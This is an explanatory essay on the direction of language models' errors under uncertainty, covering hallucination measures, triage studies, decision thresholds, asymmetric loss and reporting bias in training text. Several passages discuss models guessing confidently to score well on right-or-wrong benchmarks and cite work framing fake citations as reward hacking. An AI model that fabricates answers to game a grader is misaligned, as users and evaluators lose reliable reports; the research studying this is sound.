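# What determines the direction of a language model's errors under uncertainty

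## What it means for errors to have a direction

A language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. When it lacks a fact needed to answer a question, it can still write a fluent answer, which is often false. Researchers call this hallucination or fabrication, meaning content presented as fact that neither the model's input nor real-world evidence supports. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

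None of those dates is more alarming than another, but guesses about other missing facts can be alarming or reassuring. Suppose a model has to write a short biography of a provincial accountant and has no information about the years 2009 to 2012. It might write that the regulator suspended her over missing client money (alarming), that she prepared tax returns at a mid-sized firm (neutral), or that she kept a spotless record and won a prize for integrity (reassuring). The model has no evidence about her for any of these, but the tax returns are by far the most likely, because most accountants spend most years that way. That answer is a benign default, meaning an ordinary, low-stakes answer that would usually be right when nothing more is known. Speech recognisers also lack information when a recording falls silent, and OpenAI's Whisper has filled such pauses with invented sentences.

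The direction of a set of errors is the side of the truth they tend to fall on, along a specified scale. The most important scale below is severity, meaning how serious the stated event or condition would be if it were real.

### Rate, severity and direction

The frequency, severity and direction of a model's errors are three separate quantities, and published results often give one where a reader might assume another. Even frequency and severity can produce different rankings of the same models. *ELICITED* (2026), a test of medical triage (sorting patients by urgency), counted how often models rated a patient as less urgent than they should have. The ranking of the models changed when only the larger errors were counted.

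The word "severity" is confusing because studies define it differently. *HALAS* (2026), a study of speech recognisers, calls a hallucination severe if it contradicts or alters the meaning of what the speaker said. Three of the systems produced mostly minor insertions, while in three others more than 38% of hallucinations were severe. A recogniser that turned "the scan shows a tumour" into "the scan is clear" would get the highest severity grade, even though the error is reassuring. *Tone Matters* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures that lacked the requested detail, such as a legible name on a badge, and scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how confident and specific the invention was. A firm but harmless "3:13" for an unreadable watch therefore scores higher than a hedged guess at something terrible. A follow-up, *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination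 in Vision-Language Models* (2026), improves on this by reporting the rate and intensity of hallucinations as two independent numbers, but neither number shows the direction of the errors.

Vivid examples can mislead in the same way. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) looked at machine translation into English from languages with little training text, such as Dinka and Kanuri. Many of the fabrications had religious themes, and many others were racist, aggressive or violent. These examples show that alarming fabrications occur, but they come from a preliminary, qualitative analysis and don't show how many other fabrications were unremarkable.

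Errors can also lean along scales other than severity. Sycophancy is a lean towards the user's view, which Hong and colleagues describe as a tendency to affirm what the user assumes even when the user is wrong. Some errors lean towards "yes". *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asked six models about 62,411 nonexistent terms and names. The models failed to decline or admit ignorance on 16.2% of the questions that asked whether the thing existed, and on 33.4% of those that assumed it existed and asked what it meant.

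In medicine, a model's errors may lean towards positive findings. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, describe a patient who has asked many times about a cancer's return, which is the only reason the doctor writes that it is unlikely. A model may read the note as a sign that the doctor is actively considering a recurrence. They call this diagnostic overcall, and they planted hedged, unsupported diagnoses of this kind in hospital records. Their main model carried 24.6% of the planted diagnoses into its summaries when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main condition, and 16.1% when it does not. Standard quality scores did not reflect the change. Because the researchers planted the overcalls, the figures measure how overcalls spread, not how often models originate them.

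### How a model arrives at an answer

Three stages stand between a gap in a model's knowledge and the sentence that fills it, and any of them could tilt the result.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. It thereby picks up a prior, a sense of what is likely before it sees the particulars of a case. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage produces errors even when every sentence in the collection is true. They use the model as a classifier that labels a statement "valid" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, less some correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the classifier has little basis for telling true statements from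 false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A version of this work appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

The theorem bounds the number of errors but does not distinguish between false statements, so it gives no reason to expect 3 July over 15 June, or a suspension over a prize. Predicting the direction of an error requires knowing which wrong answers the prior favours. Hong and colleagues print a model's answer that hints at how this can work. Shown a clock with no readable time, the model said it was about 10:10 and added that clock and watch advertisements often use that time because it looks symmetrical. Evidently 10:10 is more common than other times in pictures of clocks, though not on real clocks.

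Preference tuning comes later and raises the odds of answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which such tuning reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They also argue that the field's usual tests have the opposite effect, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess always has the better expected score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

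The decoding rule comes last and picks an output from the model's probabilities. It may always take the most likely continuation or sample, so that an answer with a 10% probability appears about one time in ten. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely continuations.

### Scoring a lean

A simple score is enough for most purposes. Count the errors that are more severe than the truth (*u*), those that are less severe (*d*), and all errors together (*n*), including those that are wrong but equally severe. The net lean is (*u* − *d*)/*n*. It runs from −1, when every error understates, to +1, when every error overstates. Take two invented models that each summarise 1,000 documents:

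| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 20 | 20 |
| More severe than the truth | 14 | 5 |
| Less severe than the truth | 2 | 5 |
| Level with the truth | 4 | 10 |
| Net lean | 0.6 | 0 |

Both models have an error rate of 2%, and their errors could also have the same average size. If the first model is off by one level of severity in each of its unequal cases, and the second is off by two levels in six of its ten and by one in the other four, both average 0.8 levels per error. Only a measure that keeps the sign distinguishes them. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) makes the same point about squared error, which discards whether a model rates too high or too low. The paper therefore fits a second analysis that keeps the sign.

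The net lean ignores how large each error is, so an error from "bruise" to "fracture" counts the same as one from "bruise" to "death". In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) account for size by numbering the urgency levels 1 to 4 and averaging the predicted level minus the correct one.

Either measure can mislead when there are few errors. The first model's lean looks convincing, because a fair coin would put 14 or more of 16 unequal errors on the severe side only about twice in a thousand tries. *ALLMTS* (2026) re-ran an earlier triage method on 50 scenarios and found that 20% of its answers were too urgent and 10% too mild. The net lean is 0.33, but it rests on ten errors against five, and a fair coin produces a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. The choice of scale also matters. Both of the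 earlier methods that *ALLMTS* tested were biased towards the middle levels as well as towards urgency, but the coarser of their two scales hid the bias towards the middle.

### The floor effect

A coin flip is also the wrong comparison in many cases. If the true value is at the bottom of the scale, any error must be an overestimate.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, worked out the effect for human estimates of probability. They imagine a person who judges how common an event is by counting the remembered episodes that contain it, and who misreads each episode with a small probability *d*, equally often in both directions. If the true proportion is *P*, the average estimate is

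*P* + *d* − 2*dP*.

Suppose the event occurred in 20 of 1,000 episodes and the person misreads one episode in ten. The count loses two of the 20 real occurrences but gains 98 of the 980 other episodes, so the estimate is 116 in 1,000, nearly six times the truth. For an event that occurred in 980 episodes, the same misreading rate lowers the estimate to 884. For one that occurred in exactly half the episodes, misreading has no effect on average. The overestimate of rare events arises here even though the person has no preference for rare or dramatic events.

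Random errors on a severity scale can also lean one way, because the scale has ends. On a five-level scale, a random wrong level is always too severe when the true level is the lowest, and too severe three times in four when it is the second lowest. If all 16 of the first model's unequal errors were on documents at the second-lowest level, random errors would produce a split of at least 14 to 2 toward the severe side about one time in five. A net lean of 0.6 would then be weak evidence that the model tends to err toward severity.

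So errors lean in a direction only relative to a reference distribution of answers. That reference could be, for example, random error or real-world frequency, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accountants were suspended, and a model cannot tell which ones.

- If it tosses a coin for each, it wrongly suspends 450 and wrongly clears 50, for a net lean of 0.8.
- If it writes "suspended" at random for one in ten, matching the real frequency, it makes 90 errors each way and the lean is 0.
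- If it always gives the likeliest answer, it clears everyone, makes 100 errors, and has a lean of −1.

The last two models hold the same, perfectly accurate view of how common suspensions are. They differ only in their decoding rule.

A triage study shows how much the mix of cases can matter. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 527 clear cases with four levels of urgency. Of those cases, 262 belonged at the top level, where a wrong answer can only be too mild. Labels drawn at random would therefore have a net lean of about −0.33. Claude Opus 4.7, choosing from the four labels, was too urgent in 7.7% of cases and too mild in 7.1%. Its lean, the difference between those two rates divided by their sum, was 0.04, which is close to balanced but well above the lean of random labels.

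Weilnhammer and colleagues wrote equal numbers of psychiatric cases for each of four levels of urgency and tested 15 chatbots on them. The chatbots made 786 errors, of which 763 were too urgent and 23 too mild. The net lean, which is the difference between those two counts divided by the total, was 0.94, whereas random labels would score zero. All 23 mild errors were on emergencies, so every error on the two middle levels was towards more urgency. Answers to those middle cases could miss in either direction, so a floor effect can't explain the errors there.

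Psychologists have had a similar argument about why people overestimate the size of minorities. Some attribute this to uncertainty, which pulls estimates of small groups upwards much as noise does. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, reply that rare groups also stand out in perception and memory. In their experiments, when 45% of the faces in a display were Black, participants' estimates averaged above 50%. A pull towards any plausible expectation for a minority would have left the average below 50%. When a group made up 25% of the display, participants overestimated it more if it was Black than if it was White. Kardosh and Sklar accept that both mechanisms probably operate. Both designs can be adapted to language models, either by asking about quantities whose true value is near the middle of the scale or by comparing estimates for a dramatic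 and a dull outcome that are equally common.

### Other conditions for a fair test

A test of fabrication also needs items on which the model has no information, since otherwise a misreading of the input can pass for an invention. The unreadable pictures of Hong and colleagues and the non-existent terms of Jung and Gonen meet this condition, but neither set can measure direction without changes. One of the invented terms, "Delta Air train crash", already contained a disaster, which the model Gemma 3 12B placed in North Tarrytown, New York. A fair item has to allow a dull answer. Questions about whether non-existent things exist also allow errors in only one direction, because every wrong answer is a "yes". For this reason, Jung and Gonen also tested their models on common, real concepts, and found that the models most willing to abstain on the invented terms also tended to abstain more on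 the real ones.

Someone then has to rate severity on a fixed scale without knowing which text is fabricated, because a rater who knows may grade the fabricated text more harshly. One usable scale is the World Health Organization's five classes of harm, from none to death, which independent clinicians used to sort deliberately bad medical advice in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026). Liu and colleagues hid the source of each summary from their reviewing clinician, who found that only 14 of 24 planted diagnoses were genuine overcalls, a correction automatic labels would have missed.

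Using a language model as the rater is cheaper than using people, but riskier. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared human and model ratings of the same 64 items. In the multimodal condition, people rated errors of colour about 20 points less severe than errors of age, while GPT-4o's ratings of the two did not reliably differ. If the rater and the model being tested misjudge severity in the same way, the score could fail to show it.

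Decoding settings also need to vary, because changing the decoding rule alone moves the accountant example from 0 to −1. Current studies mostly hold them fixed. Weilnhammer and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2, Hong and colleagues used 0.7, and Linzmayer and colleagues used 1. Linzmayer and colleagues also took five samples per case, kept the most common answer and broke ties towards the more urgent label, which pushes the score slightly upward. Repeating a question at one setting is a weaker check. Weilnhammer and colleagues found this way that their chatbots' answers were very stable, but that doesn't show the answers were correct. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, methods that detect errors by looking for disagreement between answers can miss consistent errors.

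The form of the answer can affect the direction of errors more than any of this. When Linzmayer and colleagues let the models reply in ordinary conversation and had a judge model infer the urgency of the advice, every model overstated urgency less often and understated it more often. Claude Opus 4.7 went from a net lean of 0.04 to −0.82 on the same cases. Replies often opened with a soft suggestion, such as contacting a doctor, and later listed the reasons to go to an emergency department. The psychiatric chatbots showed no such reversal. When asked for a one-sentence recommendation with no urgency scale in the instructions, they were still too urgent in 39.6% of trials and too mild in 1.4%.

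Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that the bias comes from training text full of stories of mental deterioration, or from later training that makes models cautious about risk. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. They found that the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between levels. A chatbot may therefore correctly rank a case as mild and still tell the patient to go to hospital, because its threshold for that advice is low.

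## How beliefs and costs give errors a direction

Decision theory gives a formula for when an adviser, such as one of the psychiatric chatbots, should raise the alarm. The formula depends on a probability and on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a patient has a serious condition with probability *p*, and an adviser must either raise the alarm or hold back. A false alarm costs c_FA, a miss costs c_miss, and correct decisions cost nothing. Raising the alarm goes wrong only if the condition is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_FA. Holding back goes wrong only if the condition is present, so its expected cost is *p* × c_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

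(1 − *p*) × c_FA < *p* × c_miss,

which rearranges to *p* > p*, where

p* = c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If they are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and the adviser should choose the more likely answer. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/11, or 0.091. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is just under 0.01.

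*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general form in which correct decisions can have costs too. The cost of a mistake is whatever it adds to the cost of the correct decision in the same circumstances. Elkan's central point is that it can be best to act as if something were true even when it is probably false. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

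In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of ordering a test, which produces two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and orders the test between them, where it is worth its risks. A language model can similarly ask a question or abstain as a middle option.

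### One patient, four rules

The table shows what happens when a model must answer "serious" or "not serious" for many patients, each with a true chance of 0.10 of having a serious condition, given all the information in the prompt. False alarms and misses are shares of all patients.

| Belief and rule | False alarms | Misses | Net lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief (0.10), always name the likelier answer | 0 | 0.10 | −1 |
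| Accurate belief (0.10), sample the answer | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Accurate belief (0.10), answer "serious" above p* = 0.091 | 0.90 | 0 | +1 |
| Inflated belief (0.30), sample the answer | 0.27 | 0.07 | +0.59 |

The errors in the first two rows lean the same way as those from the matching rules in the accountant example, where one accountant in ten was suspended. A model that samples from an inflated belief of 0.30 answers "serious" for 30% of patients, regardless of who is ill. That gives 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 false alarms and 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07 misses per patient.

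Three of these models have the same correct belief, but their leans range from one end of the scale to the other. A lean can come from the belief, the costs or the decoding rule, and its size alone doesn't identify which. The decoding rule can also hide an inflated belief completely. For example, if a model gives "serious" a probability of 0.30, three times the correct value, but always names the likelier answer, it never answers "serious" and all its errors are misses.

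Accuracy is also a poor guide to which model is preferable. Always naming the likelier answer is right for 90% of patients, and the threshold rule for only 10%. But if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rule does the least harm of the four. Counting a false alarm as 1, its average harm per patient is 0.90, compared with 1.00 for always naming the likelier answer, 0.99 for sampling from the accurate belief and 0.97 for sampling from the inflated one. The gaps are small because a chance of 0.10 is barely above the threshold. Oddly, the inflated belief leads to less harm than the accurate one when both models sample. This is because sampling is a poor way to act on a belief when misses are so harmful, and the exaggeration happens to offset some of that harm.

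### Why choices alone do not reveal the cause

Varying the patients doesn't show whether a model's choices come from its beliefs or from how it weighs mistakes. If a model has accurate beliefs and weighs a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm, it raises the alarm whenever the odds of a serious condition are better than 1 to 10. A model that weighs the two mistakes equally but overstates the odds tenfold raises the alarm when its inflated odds are better than even, which is also when the true odds are better than 1 to 10. The two models therefore make the same choice for every patient. For the patient in the table, the true odds are 1 to 9, and the overstating model makes them 10 to 9, a probability of 0.53, so both models raise the alarm.

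To separate the effects of beliefs from those of costs, a researcher needs evidence besides the model's choices, such as the probabilities it states or how it responds when the costs change. The probability a model states might still differ from the one that drives its choice.

Elkan used the same equivalence to show how to train a classifier for unequal costs. Many learning methods produce classifiers that act at a threshold of 0.5. To move the threshold to p*, a developer can multiply the number of harmless training examples by p*/(1 − p*), which equals c_FA/c_miss. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the developer keeps one harmless example in ten. In theory, a text collection that accidentally omitted nine in ten uneventful cases would have the same effect on a learner.

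Elkan was sceptical about deliberately changing the balance of training examples, because the standard methods of the time often changed little in response. Elkan instead recommended training on the data as they are, estimating probabilities and applying the costs at the end. One common type of classifier gave probabilities that were too extreme but usually ranked cases correctly, so for it Elkan suggested finding a working threshold by trial. Such a threshold corrects for the distorted probabilities as well as reflecting costs, so an observer who took it to reflect only costs would be misled.

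### Quantities: the estimate moves with uncertainty

Many fabrications involve a quantity, such as a death toll or the length of a prison sentence. If overestimating and underestimating the quantity have unequal costs, the best estimate shifts away from the expected value.

The econometrician Clive Granger showed how unequal costs shift the best forecast in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969). If each unit of underestimate costs ten times as much as a unit of overestimate, the best forecast has a 10 in 11 chance of being too high. When the forecaster's belief follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, that forecast is about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean.

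Arnold Zellner's *Bayesian Estimation and Prediction Using Asymmetric Loss Functions* (1986) analysed a smoother alternative called LINEX, short for linear-exponential, which the economist Hal Varian had introduced for property valuation. Write Δ for the estimate minus the truth. Up to a constant multiplier, the loss is

e^(*a*Δ) − *a*Δ − 1.

When *a* is positive, the cost of large overestimates grows roughly exponentially, while the cost of large underestimates grows roughly in a straight line. A negative *a* reverses this. To find the best estimate *d* of an unknown quantity θ, take the expected loss, differentiate it with respect to *d* and set the result to zero. This gives

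e^(*ad*) × E[e^(−*a*θ)] = 1, so *d* = −(1/*a*) ln E[e^(−*a*θ)],

where E is the average over the estimator's belief about θ. If that belief is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the average is e^(−*a*μ + *a*²σ²/2), and the best estimate is

*d* = μ − *a*σ²/2.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses a lift's capacity sign, where an overestimate could kill someone, to illustrate how the harm from an error depends on the setting. Suppose a model's belief about the capacity has a mean of 1,000 kg, and *a* is 0.01 per kg, so that an overestimate of 100 kg is about twice as bad as an equal underestimate. If the standard deviation is 100 kg, the best figure for the sign is 950 kg. If it is 200 kg, the best figure is 800 kg. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the shift from the mean, and with no uncertainty there is no shift. For a death toll that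 emergency services will use to plan, underestimates are probably worse, so *a* is negative and the best figure is above the mean.

If costs cause a lean, the lean should grow when the model has less evidence about a case. A severe prior has the same effect, because the less evidence the model has, the further the prior pulls the answer. A lean that grows with uncertainty is therefore compatible with both explanations.

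### Smoke detectors and error management

Biologists have used the threshold argument to explain why bodies raise so many false alarms. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies it to panic, pain, vomiting and cough, which do little harm compared with the disasters they can prevent. If fleeing from a noise in the grass uses 100 calories, and a lion attack that fleeing would have prevented does as much harm as losing 10,000, then fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%.

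Nesse's formula is written differently from p*, but it gives the same answer when the costs share a baseline. Someone who flees from a real lion still uses 100 calories, so a miss loses only 9,900 more than the correct decision, and 100/(100 + 9,900) is also 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms, but this is true only of noises that just reach the threshold. Louder and closer noises come from lions more often, so the overall share of false alarms depends on the mix of noises and could be much lower. Nesse also points out that better information allows fewer false alarms with no loss of safety.

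The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss applied similar reasoning to judgements about other people in *Error Management Theory* (2000). Their best-known example is that men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest. On their account, missing a chance to reproduce was worse for ancestral men than being rebuffed, so selection favoured minds that overestimated interest. Johnson and co-authors (2013) argue that such biased decisions are adaptive, and extend the approach to modern problems such as how strong an earthquake a nuclear plant should withstand.

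The theory needs an independent estimate of the costs before it can predict a direction. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* (2026) uses the theory to explain why people credit others with understanding they lack, but acknowledges that it assumes an asymmetry in costs because nobody has established which error is more costly. If researchers choose the costs after seeing the bias, the theory can fit a bias in either direction. Even the example of sexual interest has this problem. According to *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age* (2026), the theory is compatible with the bias either fading or persisting as men age, and most of the evidence comes from undergraduates. *The Role of Emotion Projection, Sexual Desire, and Self-Rated Attractiveness* (Samara, Roth and Kret, 2021) discusses the possibility that people project their own interest onto a potential partner, which could explain the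 bias without involving costs.

A deeper objection, from McKay and Efferson's *The subtleties of error management* (2010), is that the theory blurs the difference between a biased belief and a biased action. If people flee from something that is probably a stick because it might be a dangerous snake, their beliefs may be accurate, and error management reduces to ordinary expected utility theory. Its distinctive claim has to be that people avoid the more harmful mistakes by holding distorted beliefs. McKay and Efferson argue that distorted beliefs could be useful only if something limits people's ability to form accurate ones. The model in the table that samples from an inflated belief has a comparable limitation, in its decision rule. It would do better to apply the right threshold to an accurate belief, but as long as it has to sample, inflating the belief reduces its losses.

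Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, used a model and an experiment to try to separate biased beliefs from biased actions. They illustrate a biased action with a bet that pays $10,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise loses $1. A person who takes the bet will lose 99 times in 100 but should still take it. In their model, unequal costs lower the strength of belief a person needs before acting, whether or not the belief is accurate. The first small departures from equal costs have the largest effects. The threshold formula shows the same pattern, since raising the cost of a miss from one to two lowers p* from 0.50 to 0.33, while raising it from ten to eleven lowers p* only from 0.091 to 0.083. When they added a built-in tendency to misread evidence, beliefs still usually moved towards the truth as people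 learned, unless the tendency was strong.

In the experiment, unequal payoffs led people to make more of the less costly errors and fewer of the more costly ones. The researchers also tried to bias people's beliefs with a prime, a cue intended to activate the tendency to see an agent behind events, but it had no detectable effect on choices. One unsuccessful prime is weak evidence that such biases don't exist, and Efferson and colleagues expect the effects of biased cognition to be hard to detect. Still, the experiment supports the simpler explanation, in which costs change what people do without changing their beliefs.

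False beliefs may sometimes be useful in themselves. McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, argue that this is true of one group, positive illusions, such as an overly favourable view of oneself. These errors lean towards reassurance rather than alarm.

Language models did not evolve under threat from predators, so the smoke detector argument applies to them only if training or instructions penalise one kind of mistake more than the other. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between tasks. Developers have an obvious reason to fear a chatbot that tells a suicidal person to wait until Monday. In the accountant's biography, the invented suspension could be defamatory, while an invented period of preparing tax returns would harm almost nobody. If the harm from each kind of mistake determined the direction of errors, models would overstate urgency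 in triage and invent bland details in biographies.

### Biased actions and honest probabilities

Unequal costs can justify giving advice, but they don't make a factual claim more likely to be true. If someone has a 10% risk of meningitis, a careful adviser may tell them to go to hospital tonight even though they are probably well, but should not tell them that they have meningitis.

The same goes for a stated probability, as scoring rules make precise. A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome, and the rule is proper if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is a standard example. It squares the difference between the reported probability *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the forecaster's true belief is *p*, the expected penalty is

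*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. For the patient with a 0.10 chance of a serious condition, the expected penalty is 0.09 for an honest report of 0.10 and 0.13 for a report of 0.30.

Now suppose a developer who worries about misses multiplies the penalty by ten whenever the patient turns out to be ill. The best report is then

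*q* = 10*p* / (10*p* + 1 − *p*),

which is 0.53 for this patient. That is exactly the figure the model with tenfold inflated odds produced earlier. Weighting the score in this way rewards a model for exaggerating, and the number it reports is no longer the chance of anything. The honest figure is also more useful to people with different priorities. Someone who considers a miss ten times as bad can act on 0.10, and someone who considers the two mistakes equally bad can hold back. A report of 0.53 would push both to act.

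A Brier score can even be seen as an average over people with different thresholds. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns *t*, where *t* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A model answers whenever its confidence *q* is above *t*, and its real chance of being right is *p*. Its average score is

*pq* + (1 − *q*²)/2,

which is highest when *q* = *p*. Apart from its scale and sign, this is the Brier score again. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this connection to train models, and the evenly spread thresholds gave its best-calibrated confidence reports.

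Pretraining also uses a proper scoring rule. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Kalai and colleagues show why this should leave a model roughly calibrated, at least in a weak sense. If multiplying the probabilities of the model's more likely outputs by a constant would reduce the penalty, training has not finished. They reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

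However, pretraining scores predictions of the next piece of text, and text is not a random sample of events. Suppose three in ten written accounts of patients like this one end in a serious diagnosis, but only one in ten real patients has one. A calibrated predictor of those accounts would give a serious diagnosis a probability of 0.30. The inflated belief in the table can therefore arise under a proper scoring rule, even if nobody assigns a higher cost to misses.

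### What rewarding guesses implies about direction

After pretraining, right-or-wrong grading becomes influential, and it favours guessing over abstaining. Kalai and colleagues show that this holds whatever the model believes, as long as at least one answer might be right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can put a model that makes far more errors ahead. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. As *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out, o4-mini still ranks slightly higher on accuracy.

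The proposed remedy is to tell the model in advance the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −*L*, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). This is the p* formula, with the error penalty in place of the false alarm and the point lost by withholding a correct answer in place of the miss. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Four frontier models given such rules abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

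This explains why a model might guess, but not how much of the guessing comes from incentives and how much from ignorance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes without separating them experimentally. The paper's design compares questions about obscure but real material with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer to either kind, but an honest reply differs between them, so the comparison can isolate the effect of the incentive.

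Neither cause by itself explains which guess a model will make. Under right-or-wrong grading, the best guess is the one most likely to match the answer key. For a yes-or-no question about a rare danger, that is "no". A model with accurate beliefs that always gave the best guess would call the patient in the table "not serious" every time, so all its errors would be misses. For this kind of question, then, pressure to guess should push errors toward the less alarming answer.

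Open questions can reverse this. Suppose there is a 0.10 chance that the regulator suspended the accountant during her missing years, and the remaining 0.90 is spread evenly over 18 ordinary jobs, at 0.05 each. If the question is "Was she suspended?", the best guess is "no". If the question is "What was she doing?" and the grader wants the specific job, the best guess is "she was suspended", because 0.10 is higher than 0.05. That guess is wrong 90% of the time, and every error is more severe than the truth. The net lean goes from −1 to +1 with no change in belief, costs or decoding rule. A dramatic event can be the most likely single answer even when it is very unlikely, because the remaining probability is split among many ordinary answers.

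A uniform penalty for wrong answers affects these two questions differently. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, a model still answers "no" to the yes-or-no question, with a confidence of 0.90, and so misses every real suspension. On the open question, its best guess has a confidence of 0.10, so it abstains and no longer invents suspensions. A stricter test could therefore make a model's remaining errors milder, because its severe guesses were the less confident ones. If they were the more confident ones, a stricter test could have the opposite effect.

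Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish between errors of different magnitudes. Other theories about the frequency of hallucination don't either. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, define a hallucination as any output outside a set of acceptable ones, so an invented prize counts the same as an invented suspension. They prove that enough good training data, with suitable methods, can make hallucinations as rare as one likes, even though every model must hallucinate on infinitely many possible inputs.

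Designers can explicitly set the direction of a system's errors by treating one kind of error as worse than another. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system for checking scientific claims, built on the assumption that wrongly supporting a claim is worse than wrongly refuting one and that abstaining carries no penalty. The system splits a claim into conditions and compares each with the evidence. It refutes the claim if even one critical condition is contradicted, but supports it only if there is evidence for all of them. If there is strong evidence both for and against a condition, the system treats that condition as contradicted.

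These rules favour refutation, which can be alarming if the claim is "this drug is safe" or reassuring if it is "this drug causes strokes". The evaluation counts all wrong labels equally, so it cannot show whether the rules reduced the mistakes that Abdaljalil and colleagues consider worst.

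## What published text over-represents

How far text distorts the frequency of events depends on how much more often people write up one kind of case than another:

odds in text = odds in the world × (reports per serious case / reports per ordinary case).

If serious cases are 10% of all cases and people write them up just under four times as often as ordinary ones, they make up 30% of the cases in text. That is enough to turn the earlier patient's true chance of 0.10 into the inflated belief of 0.30. The studies below found many ratios much larger than four.

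### Why ordinary facts go unsaid

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, about four times as often as "breathed" and nearly five times as often as "hugged". Writers said a person "was late" 15 times as often as they said a person "was on time". Some everyday acts were common, though. "Laughed" appeared more often than "murdered", and "spoke" appeared four times as often.

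Their comparison of crashes shows how large the gap can get. The last column below divides their count of mentions by their count of crashes.

| | US crashes, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The ratios are rough, because people also write about crashes abroad, in earlier decades and in novels. But even if they were off by a factor of a hundred, plane crashes would still be heavily over-represented compared with car crashes.

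One of the two main reasons Gordon and Van Durme give for reporting bias comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. Listeners already assume that a man has two legs and that a pencil is yellow, so people mention it when a man has one leg or a pencil is blue. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) likewise found that writers mentioned an object's colour less often if the object had only one typical colour. On most measures, the colours in text also matched human judgements worst for those objects.

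The second reason is that people write about what they value. A report on a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed and people killed, but seldom says how many chipmunks died.

Only the second reason has much to do with severity. Under Grice's principle, writers leave out whatever readers can predict, including terrible things. In one of Gordon and Van Durme's examples, a writer who reports that a suicide bomber blew himself up need not add that he died. Writers also leave out unusual facts that are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left arm. The facts they report tend to be surprising and important, whether they concern a disaster or a prize.

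### Causes of death in the news

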